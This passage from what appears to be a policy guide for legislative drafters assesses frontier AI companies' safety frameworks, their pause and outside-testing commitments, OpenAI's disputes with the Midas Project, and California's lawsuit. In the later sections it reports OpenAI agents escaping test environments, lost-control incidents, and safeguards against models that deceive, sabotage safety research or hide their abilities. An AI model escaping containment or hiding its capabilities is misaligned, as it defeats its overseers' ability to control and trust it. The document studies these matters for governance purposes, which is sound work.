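All twelve policies contain safeguards for deployed models, some form of accountability and a process for updating the policy. Eleven cover the security of model weights. Nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting deployment, and nine specify when or how often the company will evaluate its models. Eight give conditions for halting development. Only seven commit the company to drawing out a model's full capabilities during testing. This gap is worrying because a test that doesn't draw them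 out can make a dangerous model look safe.

The policies also differ in the risks they cover and the evaluations they call for. Most deal with biological weapons and hacking, but Cohere's concentrates on harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs. Google DeepMind's includes harmful manipulation, which OpenAI's and Meta's do not list among their main risks. Naver plans to evaluate its systems every quarter, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold, while Amazon promises evaluations "on an ongoing basis". xAI and Magic rely much more than most on numerical benchmark scores.

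METR counts whether an element is present, so its tally is a poor guide to how strong that element is. It includes both Meta and NVIDIA among the eight developers with conditions for halting development. Meta says it "will stop development" if a model reaches its critical threshold and the company cannot mitigate the risk, while NVIDIA mentions "mechanisms to pause development when necessary". Only Meta's clause would help someone drafting a duty to stop.

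Accountability is an even looser category. It covers both the annual third-party review at Anthropic and Cohere's practice of giving its chief scientist the final say on whether a product is safe. In METR's accountability quotations, only four of the twelve developers (Anthropic, Magic, Meta and OpenAI) mention outsiders who help assess their models. Magic says only that its engineers will run evaluations "potentially in collaboration with external advisers", and Meta brings in external experts "where appropriate". Of the four, only OpenAI describes an outside organisation evaluating a model independently. METR quotes selected passages, so the full frameworks may contain more, but "twelve of twelve have accountability" does not mean that all twelve commit to outside testing.

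### Tests for precedent

Even a firm, specific clause can be poor precedent if only one company has it, or if the company adopted it last month because a law required it. Six tests help separate strong precedent from weak: how many developers follow the practice, how long they have done so, how specific it is, whether they have carried it out, whether they adopted it independently, and whether the law required it.

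Counting commitments can mislead because developers differ so much in what they build. METR notes that some companies had not yet trained a frontier model when they wrote their policies and promised intensive evaluations only once their models came close. Magic, for example, promised to begin a full system of dangerous-capability evaluations when a model scored above 50% on a public coding benchmark. Until a model reaches the trigger, such a clause counts only as a promise, not as an existing practice.

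It is harder than it looks to judge whether companies adopted a practice independently. If twelve companies each worked out for themselves that outside testing was worthwhile, that would be impressive evidence. The evidence is weaker if they copied one company or signed the same pledge, although each copier has at least decided that it could bear the burden. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) describes how Anthropic encourages copying. Amodei asks recruits who say they chose the company because of a responsible practice to tell the employers they turned down, and he says those employers then almost always take more interest in the practice. If he is right, this is good for safety, but it means that a practice can spread across the industry without each company judging it on its merits.

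In his essay, Amodei reports that Anthropic voluntarily committed to "embedded evaluators", outsiders with access like an employee's, and has begun working with some. He also proposes embedded evaluators as one of five elements of federal legislation, and presents Anthropic's voluntary actions as evidence that it believes in those elements. The practice is useful evidence that such access is possible. But Anthropic adopted it partly to support a law, so citing it as standard industry practice would be misleading.

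International lawyers have a well-developed version of these tests. Under the Statute of the International Court of Justice, custom counts as law when it is "a general practice accepted as law". States must generally follow the practice, and they must do so from a sense of legal obligation (*opinio juris*). In *North Sea Continental Shelf* (1969), Denmark and the Netherlands argued that custom bound West Germany to divide the seabed along a line equidistant from the neighbouring coasts. The Court disagreed, holding that the practice had to be extensive and virtually uniform, and had to include the states whose interests the rule specially affected. It also observed that states follow many rules of ceremony and protocol almost invariably, but out of courtesy, convenience or tradition rather than legal duty.

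For AI, the specially affected parties are the few companies with the most capable models, so five of them count for more than a dozen smaller firms. The sense of obligation is harder to find. In September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which says frontier developers should have an independent external auditor or evaluator check that their internal controls work. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) also describes the terms as an invitation to "police yourselves". The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, which implies that they did not think the law already required them.

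The analogy with custom has limits. States make international law partly through their own conduct, so a court must be strict about which conduct counts. But a legislature can impose a duty that no company has ever accepted. A company's motive for a practice still matters to a drafter because it helps to predict whether the company will continue once the practice is against its interests. A developer that admits testers for publicity may stop when they find something embarrassing.

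### When a law becomes evidence for itself

Denmark and the Netherlands also faced a problem that AI drafters face now. They cited about fifteen cases in which states had used the equidistance method, but over half of those states had joined, or soon joined, a treaty that contained it. The Court concluded that these states were presumably applying the treaty, so their conduct was not evidence of a separate custom.

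Company frameworks have the same difficulty, because they both shape laws and respond to them. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the early frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Developers have since revised their frameworks with those rules in mind, so the revised texts don't give a drafter independent support for a similar rule.

For example, SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe its approach to "using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks". A drafter who surveyed frameworks in 2026 would expect every framework covered by the law to discuss third parties. But a developer can meet the requirement by describing very little outside testing, and the drafter would still find that addressing the subject is a widespread practice.

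Sometimes the influence is visible in the wording. In version 3.0 of its framework, published in September 2025, two months after the EU code, Google DeepMind says it reassesses a model when changes may have undermined its case that the "risks stemming from the model are acceptable". The code uses the same phrase, with "systemic" before "risks", and both texts then use the words "materially undermined". METR printed the two passages in the same chapter. Google DeepMind's passage cannot count as independent support for the code's approach, though the similarity doesn't make its reassessments any less useful.

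CSIS calls the wider process coevolution because many of the same people worked on the laws and the voluntary frameworks between late 2023 and 2025. Yoshua Bengio, for instance, publicly supported California's SB 1047 and, soon after its veto, began chairing the EU code's working group on technical risk mitigation. CSIS also suggests that the final, milder version of SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", with New York and Massachusetts moving quickly towards the same text. One of the nine texts in its comparison is a proposal that Anthropic wrote for legislators.

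A drafter can better judge whether a company chose a clause freely by finding and dating its earliest version. The most useful dates for comparison are July 2025, when the EU code appeared, and September 2025, when California's governor signed SB 53. The best evidence of free choice is a clause that a company adopted before both dates and that goes further than either text requires. Anthropic's annual third-party review is fairly good evidence, because it was already in version 2.2 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, and SB 53 requires developers only to describe their use of third parties. Even so, the commitment was not fully independent of the EU code, since drafts of the code had been circulating for months and developers had been commenting on them.

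Frameworks written to meet a legal requirement can still show that companies are able to comply, and often how, but not that developers would have done the same without the law.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

How long a promise has lasted is usually easy to check, but it doesn't guarantee that the promise will last much longer. Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, committed the company to stop if its safeguards fell behind its models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the wording, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that case. The principle survived several revisions. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model only if either the model's abilities were far enough below the danger thresholds, or the stronger safeguards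 were in place and a follow-up assessment had confirmed that they were enough.

Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its policy on 24 February. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The requirement for a strong argument that the risk is contained moved largely into its recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

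Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on every developer's models, so if one careful company stops while the others carry on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful company could also no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

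Anthropic replaced the old promise with two narrower commitments to delay. The first applies when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The second applies when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can argue convincingly that it has contained the risk. Anthropic will then wait until it can match them. Neither commitment covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in cases its commitments do not cover, but it has not promised to. If all the leading developers made the same two commitments and none could show the others a convincing safety argument, none would be obliged to stop in a close race.

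The Anthropic employee who led the rewrite defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The employee argues that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had explicitly warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers were not making similar ones. The employee also accepts that people easily got the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause whatever happened, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. The employee had wanted the change for about a year and thought some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work.

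Critics took the earlier promise at face value. PC Gamer called it Anthropic's "defining safety promise", and the Future of Life Institute listed the change among the pledges that leading developers had weakened or dropped. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* discussed an earlier essay about such commitments, which had promised delay "if needed", and thought it would be odd if that had silently meant "unless other groups are not also delaying". But the essay had also warned that voluntary commitments might be too hard to enforce universally.

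Both sides are partly right, and careful coding would have captured both points. The promise to pause had a strong verb and a fairly clear trigger, so readers had good reason to take it seriously. But Anthropic could amend the document, so every clause in it holds only until the company changes it. Under version 3.4, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic must publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect, so a commitment could disappear with no advance notice. A drafter should record these amendment rules once for each document and read every promise in light of them.

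Anthropic's later conduct still showed restraint. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit. That month it also released its Mythos model only to vetted organisations, because of the model's ability to find security flaws. CSIS pointed out that no authority could have forced it to do so. According to Eadicicco (2026), on 30 November, nine months after dropping the promise, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. Holding back a release is less drastic than stopping training, which the original promise covered.

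A drafter who cited the pause clause as settled practice in January 2026 would have been wrong by March, and concluding in March that Anthropic would no longer hold anything back would have proved wrong by December. The text of a commitment and the developer's conduct therefore need separate rows, each with its own date.

The episode also supports the case for binding law. If a company cannot keep a promise alone because its rivals might overtake it, placing the same duty on all of them would remove much of that reason, at least for the developers that the law can reach. Anthropic says that having third parties govern all the relevant developers is probably the best way to implement its industry-wide recommendations. A sceptic could reply that any company wanting to drop a burdensome promise would blame its competitors, and that the feared race had not yet arisen. Under either explanation,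 a promise that lasted less than two and a half years is poor evidence that developers will keep such commitments voluntarily.

### Counting outside testing

Suppose the drafter now wants to know how many developers support the outside-testing clause. The answer depends on how many conditions the drafter adds:

| Condition added | Developers left |
|---|---|
| Signed the Seoul commitments, which mention outside evaluation | 20 |
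| Published a safety framework by December 2025 | 12 |
| Agreed to let a US government body test models before release | 5 |
| Made that agreement before the EU code and SB 53 existed | 2 |
| Made it separately from any other developer | 0 |

The count falls from twenty to twelve because some signatories never published a framework. It falls to five when only agreements with an actual tester are counted, rather than general promises. These five are Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The quoted accountability clauses of four companies bring outsiders into assessing their models, but only Anthropic and OpenAI are in both groups. A drafter who searched only the frameworks would therefore get a similar total but a partly different list of companies.

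Anthropic and OpenAI are also the two with early agreements, which date from August 2024. The other three signed theirs in 2026, around the time that Mythos had led the White House to consider a government review of powerful models before release. No statute forced those three to sign, but a company might well prefer a negotiated agreement to an order. Even the two early agreements were not fully separate decisions, because both companies signed with the same government institute, which announced the agreements on the same day. They are better evidence of one successful initiative by the institute than of two companies independently reaching the same conclusion.

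The table has no row for specificity, but including one would also have brought the number to zero. In the clauses coded above, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI specifies how long testers will have with a model or says that a bad result will stop its release. A drafter will have to find those details outside the frameworks.

The table also has no row for whether the developers have carried out the practice. An agreement to allow testing is still a promise, so confirming that the testing happened takes other evidence, such as system cards and the testers' accounts. Until someone has checked, the drafter can safely write only that five leading developers have agreed to let a government body test their models before release, and that two of them agreed before the EU code and SB 53 existed.

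## Checking whether companies do what they say

Drafters may find that a company's promise is too vague for anyone to show it was broken, or that it is clear but the company didn't keep it. Suppose one developer says it "may seek outside input where appropriate", and another says it "will give an outside laboratory two weeks with every new model before release". If both release new models for a year without letting in an outside tester, only the second has broken its promise, though the first has done no more for the public.

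Adherence, meaning whether a developer does what its own document says, can be tested fairly only where the promises are clear. Counting broken promises would favour the companies that promised least. A drafter should find out how much a company promised before checking whether it delivered.

### How much the frameworks promise

SaferAI, where the critic Siméon Campos works, tried to measure this in December 2025. Its paper, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assesses the twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from older high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them and deciding how much is acceptable, treating them with safeguards, and governing the whole process.

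A framework earned 0% on a criterion it did not mention, 25% for a partial answer, 50% for a moderate one and 100% for an exemplary one, with a few steps in between. To meet one criterion, for example, a company has to state the most risk it will accept in each area, either as a quantity, such as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage, or as a described scenario. Wording such as "we may consider" earned less than "we will", so the scores partly measure how vague the wording is.

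Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33%. The last column below shows what a company would score if it copied the strongest text from any of the twelve companies on each criterion.

| Area | Median | Best single company | Best text combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Treatment | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Identification | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
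| Analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

Governance scores highest when the companies' best clauses are combined, but most companies have not adopted those clauses, and the typical company scores no better on governance than on safeguards. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero. The researchers call risk analysis the weakest area because even the combined best clauses score only 39% and ten companies scored below 22%. Risk identification has a slightly lower median, mostly because hardly any company commits to looking for kinds of danger that nobody has listed yet.

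Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it will tolerate, which is the most important result for checking adherence. Their thresholds often rest on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no way to measure them. If a company promises to keep risk acceptable but never explains what it would accept, no later event can show that it broke the promise. The researchers conclude that the frameworks may be more useful for helping companies improve their own risk management than for helping outsiders hold them to account.

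They also make fair allowance for a young field by describing their criteria as an aspirational benchmark that no AI developer yet meets. A score of 34% therefore measures distance from a standard that Campos and others proposed in 2025, and is not a failing grade in the ordinary sense. Campos was also one of the graders.

The ranking depends heavily on what the graders chose to count. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta only 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. The results differ because SaferAI graded only the frameworks, while other assessments also count work such as safety research and model cards. In its framework, Meta describes its threat scenarios in more detail, while Google DeepMind uses more discretionary phrases. Even in SaferAI's own figures, Google DeepMind would lead by about 22% to 21% if safeguards counted double. SaferAI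 also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third, as the researchers disclose.

A drafter can rely more on the findings about single criteria than on the overall rankings, since the researchers published a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores. For example, anyone can read the frameworks to check the claim that no company defines its risk tolerance well. The claim that Meta's framework is better than Google DeepMind's depends mostly on how the criteria are weighted.

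*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* takes every commitment at face value and does not measure whether companies keep it, so a company could score well with thresholds too high to catch anything, or with promises it ignores. The paper gives the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. Grok 4 also exceeded the hacking thresholds in xAI's draft framework. The final version, published that August, no longer contained those thresholds, so xAI could no longer break them.

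### What the White House signers disclosed

The broadest evidence about companies' conduct comes from *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which scored all sixteen signers: seven from July 2023, eight from that September, and Apple from July 2024.

The pledges include no criteria for judging success, so the researchers had to write their own. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoting the original text. The red-teaming commitment became three questions: whether the company attacks its own models, whether it brings in independent experts, and whether the work covers every kind of risk on the White House's list. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 75.6% of the pairs, and the whole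 team discussed the rest. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to the vagueness of the pledges.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. The July 2023 signers averaged 69.0% and the September signers 44.6%.

The early signers may have scored higher for reasons other than sincerity. Six of the seven also belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that publishes guidance on meeting such commitments, and the seventh, Inflection, scored only 37%. Most of the seven also build the largest models, which the pledges were about. Wang and colleagues doubt that the extra two months made much difference, since both groups had more than fifteen months before the scoring. They suspect that the commitments suited the first group's business better.

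The lowest scores were for protecting model weights. The average is reported as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The two figures differ only because Palantir has 0% in one version of the results and 100% in the other. If Palantir's score is 0%, eleven of the sixteen companies scored 0%.

The 17% is best read as a measure of what companies disclosed about security. The study does not show that they leave their models unguarded. A zero means that the researchers found no public document good enough to earn the point, and only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything. A company with excellent security has a reason not to describe it, since doing so could help a thief. Some of the signers hardly develop models, so they have few weights to protect.

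The need for secrecy doesn't fully excuse companies for not disclosing more, though. Each of the three points on model weights went to at least one company, so some disclosure is evidently possible. Wang and colleagues think most of the other companies could share more without hurting their security or profits.

High scores also need careful interpretation. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated sound and images, partly because those that make no such content received the points automatically. Meta's partnerships with child-safety groups earned it the point for protecting children, although its end-to-end encryption prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation on its platforms. Even a full score would not show that the pledge changed a company's behavior, because the company might have done the same work without signing.

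The indicator on independent experts is the useful one for the drafter's clause. Eight of the sixteen companies met it: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Scale AI and Stability AI. Amazon, Inflection and Microsoft did not, though all three had promised outside red-teaming in July 2023. A drafter can write that half the signers had published evidence of outside red-teaming by the end of 2024, but not that the other half broke their promise.

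### OpenAI and the Midas Project

OpenAI came first in the White House study and second in SaferAI's, so it is one of the more forthcoming developers. But in 2026 it faced repeated accusations of breaking its own rules, and because it had published so much, outsiders could argue about the exact wording of those rules.

The February dispute concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. In the model's system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI announced that it was treating a model as "High" in hacking ability under its Preparedness Framework for the first time. It applied the rating without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

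A nonprofit watchdog called the Midas Project then alleged that OpenAI had broken the framework, and with it SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. As Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, the Midas Project argued that a High rating for hacking required special safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before release.

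OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It had tried to clarify in the system card that the extra safeguards were necessary only when High hacking ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it and relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its internal experts.

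Critics were unconvinced. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, thought the text was unambiguous. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks on its own, and said that a company that finds its rules unclear should fix them before releasing a model they might apply to.

The disagreement was over what OpenAI had promised, as hardly anyone disputed what it had done. If the Midas Project read the framework correctly, OpenAI broke a clear commitment, whereas if OpenAI's reading is correct, it kept a commitment worded so badly that informed readers misunderstood it. OpenAI also treated doubt about its model's hacking ability as a reason for caution, but accepted imperfect tests as enough to rule out long-range autonomy.

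The Midas Project, which made the accusation, lists the episode under "Evading the rules" in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* and argues that commitments tend to give way when they conflict with a release. California's attorney general, who enforces SB 53, would neither confirm nor deny an investigation at the time. The same safeguard came up again in July, after OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) reported that some experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly applied the safeguard to models in large-scale use inside the company.

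By September the argument had moved to a different document. In May OpenAI had published OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the policy that SB 53 requires, while keeping its older Preparedness Framework in use. The two overlap, but they sort risks differently:

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, according to OpenAI | The foundation of how it manages the most serious risks | Shows how its practices fit specific legal requirements |
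| Main categories | Biological and chemical threats, hacking, AI self-improvement | Hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
| Ratings | High and Critical | Risk tiers one to three in each category |
| Ratings in the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra system cards | Yes | No |

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported on 14 September a new allegation by the Midas Project that OpenAI had violated SB 53 at least three times during the year. OpenAI had committed in the Frontier Governance Framework to assess each new model in all four categories and assign it a tier in each. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, and none of their system cards mentioned a tier. The Midas Project was most troubled by the missing assessment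 of loss of control, the danger that AI systems slip out of human control, because OpenAI had been warning the public about that danger.

OpenAI answered that it was "confident" in its compliance and that it publishes its findings through system cards and frameworks. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer framework as explaining how that approach meets regulatory requirements. It had introduced the newer framework in similar terms, as applying the relevant parts of its approach to particular legal obligations.

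This reply works better for some categories than for others. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for hacking, which is probably at least as informative as a tier. But the Preparedness Framework has no matching rating for harmful manipulation. The Midas Project's complaint that the older framework contains no assessment of loss of control is a little too simple. SaferAI gave OpenAI's framework its top mark for classifying known risks, partly because it names related abilities such as hiding skills and undermining safeguards. Naming an ability to watch is still less than putting a model in a tier, which comes with safeguards.

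The missing tiers are easier to check than the missing safeguards in February because anyone can search a system card. But the search has the same limit as the White House study. It shows that OpenAI did not publish tiers in those cards, but not whether someone there assigned them privately. Failing to assign a tier and failing to publish one are separate breaches, if they are breaches at all, so a drafter who repeats the allegation should specify which one they mean.

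### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the July incident and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued the company on 16 November. No court has ruled on the claims, and the state pleads its facts "based on information and belief", a standard phrase for what a plaintiff believes but has not yet proved.

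According to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI repeatedly assured users and the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in isolated environments strong enough to stop them from breaking out and doing damage. The state calls both assurances misleading. It alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the July incident that its AI agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. It also alleges that OpenAI kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak for the models it was building, and that it did not follow its own internal policies.

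OpenAI had already admitted that its models escaped, so the dispute is mainly about whether its earlier assurances were deceptive and whether its conduct was unlawful.

Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. If the figures are right, people should be careful about relying on published incident counts. OpenAI may have used a wider definition of an incident with investigators than in public, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that it hid more than 50 serious incidents. The state says OpenAI refused to give it detailed information about all the known incidents, which is one reason outsiders can't tell how serious the undisclosed ones were.

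The caption of the complaint cites California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. The state is asking for court orders to end the alleged practices and remove the danger, along with restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant.

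SB 53 is not in the caption, and *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) likewise describes claims of unfair competition and public nuisance. This may be because the state had said that the July incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold, as *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports. SB 53 could still matter indirectly, since breaking another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. But the judge could decide the case without considering whether OpenAI should have published risk tiers.

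OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told reporters that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem. Smalley quotes the fullest version of the statement, in which OpenAI lists a technical report, an independent report that it commissioned, notices to affected organisations and stronger safeguards. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general and will continue to. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) also quotes Pusateri's complaint that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

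Most of that statement concerns what OpenAI did after July, so it barely addresses the allegation that its earlier assurances were misleading. The complaint about being singled out is more useful to a drafter than it may be to a judge, since other companies' failures would not make a false statement true. If every major lab has the same problem, a developer that no one has sued may just have disclosed less, and a drafter shouldn't treat its fewer known problems as evidence that it behaved better.

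In the suit, California is trying to hold a company to its public assurances through general laws that were not written for AI. If it succeeds, a developer's voluntary statements about safety will carry some legal risk even where no AI statute applies. Specific assurances would probably be easier to enforce this way than general ones, since a judge can more easily decide whether testers had two weeks with a model than whether monitoring was "robust".

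### Using a practice with a mixed record

A drafter will want to mention OpenAI in the notes to the bill, because its record is so well documented. As of early December 2026, the notes could safely use some claims and not others:

| Claim | Status | How to use it |
|---|---|---|
| The system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contain no risk tiers | Readers can check the cards | State it as fact, with the date |
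| OpenAI never assigned those tiers | Unknown outside the company | Ask OpenAI |
| The missing tiers violate SB 53 | The Midas Project alleges it and OpenAI denies it | Attribute it and include the denial |
| GPT-5.3-Codex needed extra safeguards | The two sides read the framework differently | Cite it as an example of unclear wording |
| Experimental models escaped their test environment in July | OpenAI admits it | State it as fact |
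| OpenAI's assurances about monitoring and containment were misleading | California alleges it in court | Attribute it and check the case before publication |

When a practice has a mixed record, the right rule depends on why it failed. The record alone is not a reason to drop the practice from the bill, just as the tugs' broken radios were not a reason for Learned Hand to excuse their owner.

Sometimes the company could not do what it promised. OpenAI had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, so a statute that imposed a duty once a model reached "long-range autonomy" would raise the February argument again. The drafter would do better to choose a measurable trigger, or to apply the duty whenever the developer can't rule out the ability.

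In other cases, a company has not done something that looks easy, or has not shown that it did. For example, assigning a model to one of three tiers and publishing the result takes little effort once the company has assessed the model. A rule could help a great deal here, provided it names the document in which the result must appear. Otherwise, a company with two overlapping frameworks can report against one and point to the other when asked.

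Companies have also carried out some practices that did not work well enough, such as OpenAI's isolation of its test environments. A rule can still require such a practice, but should not treat the company's existing version as sufficient.

Published evidence of outside testing exists for half the White House signers, with little detail about what the testers did. A sensible next step would be for a legislative committee to write to each developer that promised outside testing and request the tester's name, the test dates, the model version and the kind of access given for its last three releases. The committee could then put the same questions to the testers. If both accounts agree, the drafter has good evidence of a real practice, but if only the developer vouches for it, the drafter's notes should present it as the developer's claim.

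The clause can remove much of the doubt that made the White House study hard to interpret. It could require each system card either to name the outside testers and the dates of their work, or to state that no outsider tested the model. A developer that left the entry blank would then be in breach, and nobody would have to guess whether it had failed to disclose outside testing or had not arranged any.

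## What an unaudited document leaves unknown

The outside laboratory named in a system card may confirm to the committee the dates of its two weeks of testing. The drafter still doesn't know whether another laboratory found a serious problem, or whether the company's staff had been using the model for months before anyone tested it.

Lawmakers increasingly depend on such statements. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way of producing evidence for later laws. In its account, California trusts developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check the claims. ARI, an advocacy group, objects that the law gives the state no systematic way to check them. If nobody checks, an error in a company document can end up in the next statute.

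An audit (a check by an independent person with access to non-public evidence) would catch some of these errors, but very few developers have had one. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues found in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that most outside evaluators had only an ordinary user's access at the end of 2025.

### What readers cannot see

The most obvious gap is the tests a developer ran but didn't report, or never ran. According to Brundage and colleagues, system cards often omit the methods behind a test and sometimes don't name the outside evaluators. Public documents also rarely give enough detail to show whether the developer softened or withheld a bad result.

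Companies also redact, often for good reason. Developers already withhold details of how a model might help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, since those details could help an attacker. But readers can't tell whether a redaction hides dangerous information or merely embarrassing information. Anthropic's chief executive has promised not to redact embedded evaluators' findings merely because they are unfavourable, though the company may still remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Lilian Edwards, a professor of law, as saying that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

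Exceptions are harder to notice than redactions because nothing on the page marks them. A framework describes the normal procedure. If a manager waived a test because the launch date was close, or accepted weaker safeguards for one large customer, readers will see the rule and assume that everyone followed it.

Readers usually can't tell how much effort went into a test. "We evaluated the model's hacking ability" could describe two engineers working for an afternoon or twenty working for a month. The smaller effort is much more likely to miss a dangerous ability, so a company that tries less may publish more reassuring results.

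Finally, a system card normally appears on release day, by which time the developer's staff may have been using the model for a while, perhaps with fewer safeguards than customers get. A developer could also keep its most dangerous model for internal use and never publish a card for it. OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment during internal work. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, but the summaries are private, so they don't help drafters elsewhere.

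Even a complete and honest account of one model can mislead someone who applies it to the whole company. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error". A developer may control its main product well but have weaker safeguards on a version built for one customer. It may give the tested model a new tool the week after the test. It may have an excellent login system for customers but poor protection for the servers that hold the model's weights.

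### Selective disclosure

A company can mislead readers without writing anything false, by publishing only the facts that suit it. Suppose a model has a dangerous flaw, and each outside test has a 70% chance of finding it. A developer that commissions one test and publishes the result regardless of the outcome will report a clean result 30% of the time. If it commissions five tests and publishes only the best result, it will report a clean one 83% of the time, because there is only a 17% chance that all five tests find the flaw (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17).

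The system card would contain the same true sentence in both cases. The real figure for five tests would probably be lower than 83%, because laboratories that use similar methods tend to miss the same flaws. The developer would still gain from being able to choose.

Scientists deal with this problem through pre-registration, writing down their questions, measures and criteria for success before they see results. Brundage and colleagues recommend it for audits. A drafter can get part of the benefit by changing one word in the outside-testing clause, so that developers must list *all* the outside tests they commissioned for a model, including any they ended early.

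### How much a published claim is worth

A simple calculation with invented figures shows how much a company's statement should change a drafter's mind. In this example, 100 of 200 developers follow some practice, such as giving outside testers the final version of a model. Before reading anything, a drafter would give each developer a 50% chance of following it.

Suppose that 100 of 200 developers follow a practice. 90% of them would publish a claim that they follow it, and so would 50% of the other developers, because they are careless, optimistic or dishonest. The drafter would then see 140 claims, of which 90 are true, so a published claim would raise the chance that a developer follows the practice from 50% to 64%. If penalties for false statements reduced the share of false claimants among the other developers to 20%, there would be 110 claims, of which 90 are true, and the chance would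 be 82%.

An audit can remove more of the false claims. If 95% of followers and 10% of non-followers passed, about 86 followers and 5 non-followers would remain from the 140 claims made without penalties, so a remaining claim would have a 94% chance of being true. If the auditor only reviewed paperwork and half the non-followers passed, that chance would be 77%.

| What the drafter has | Followers remaining | Non-followers remaining | Chance the developer follows the practice |
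|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| A published claim | 90 | 50 | 64% |
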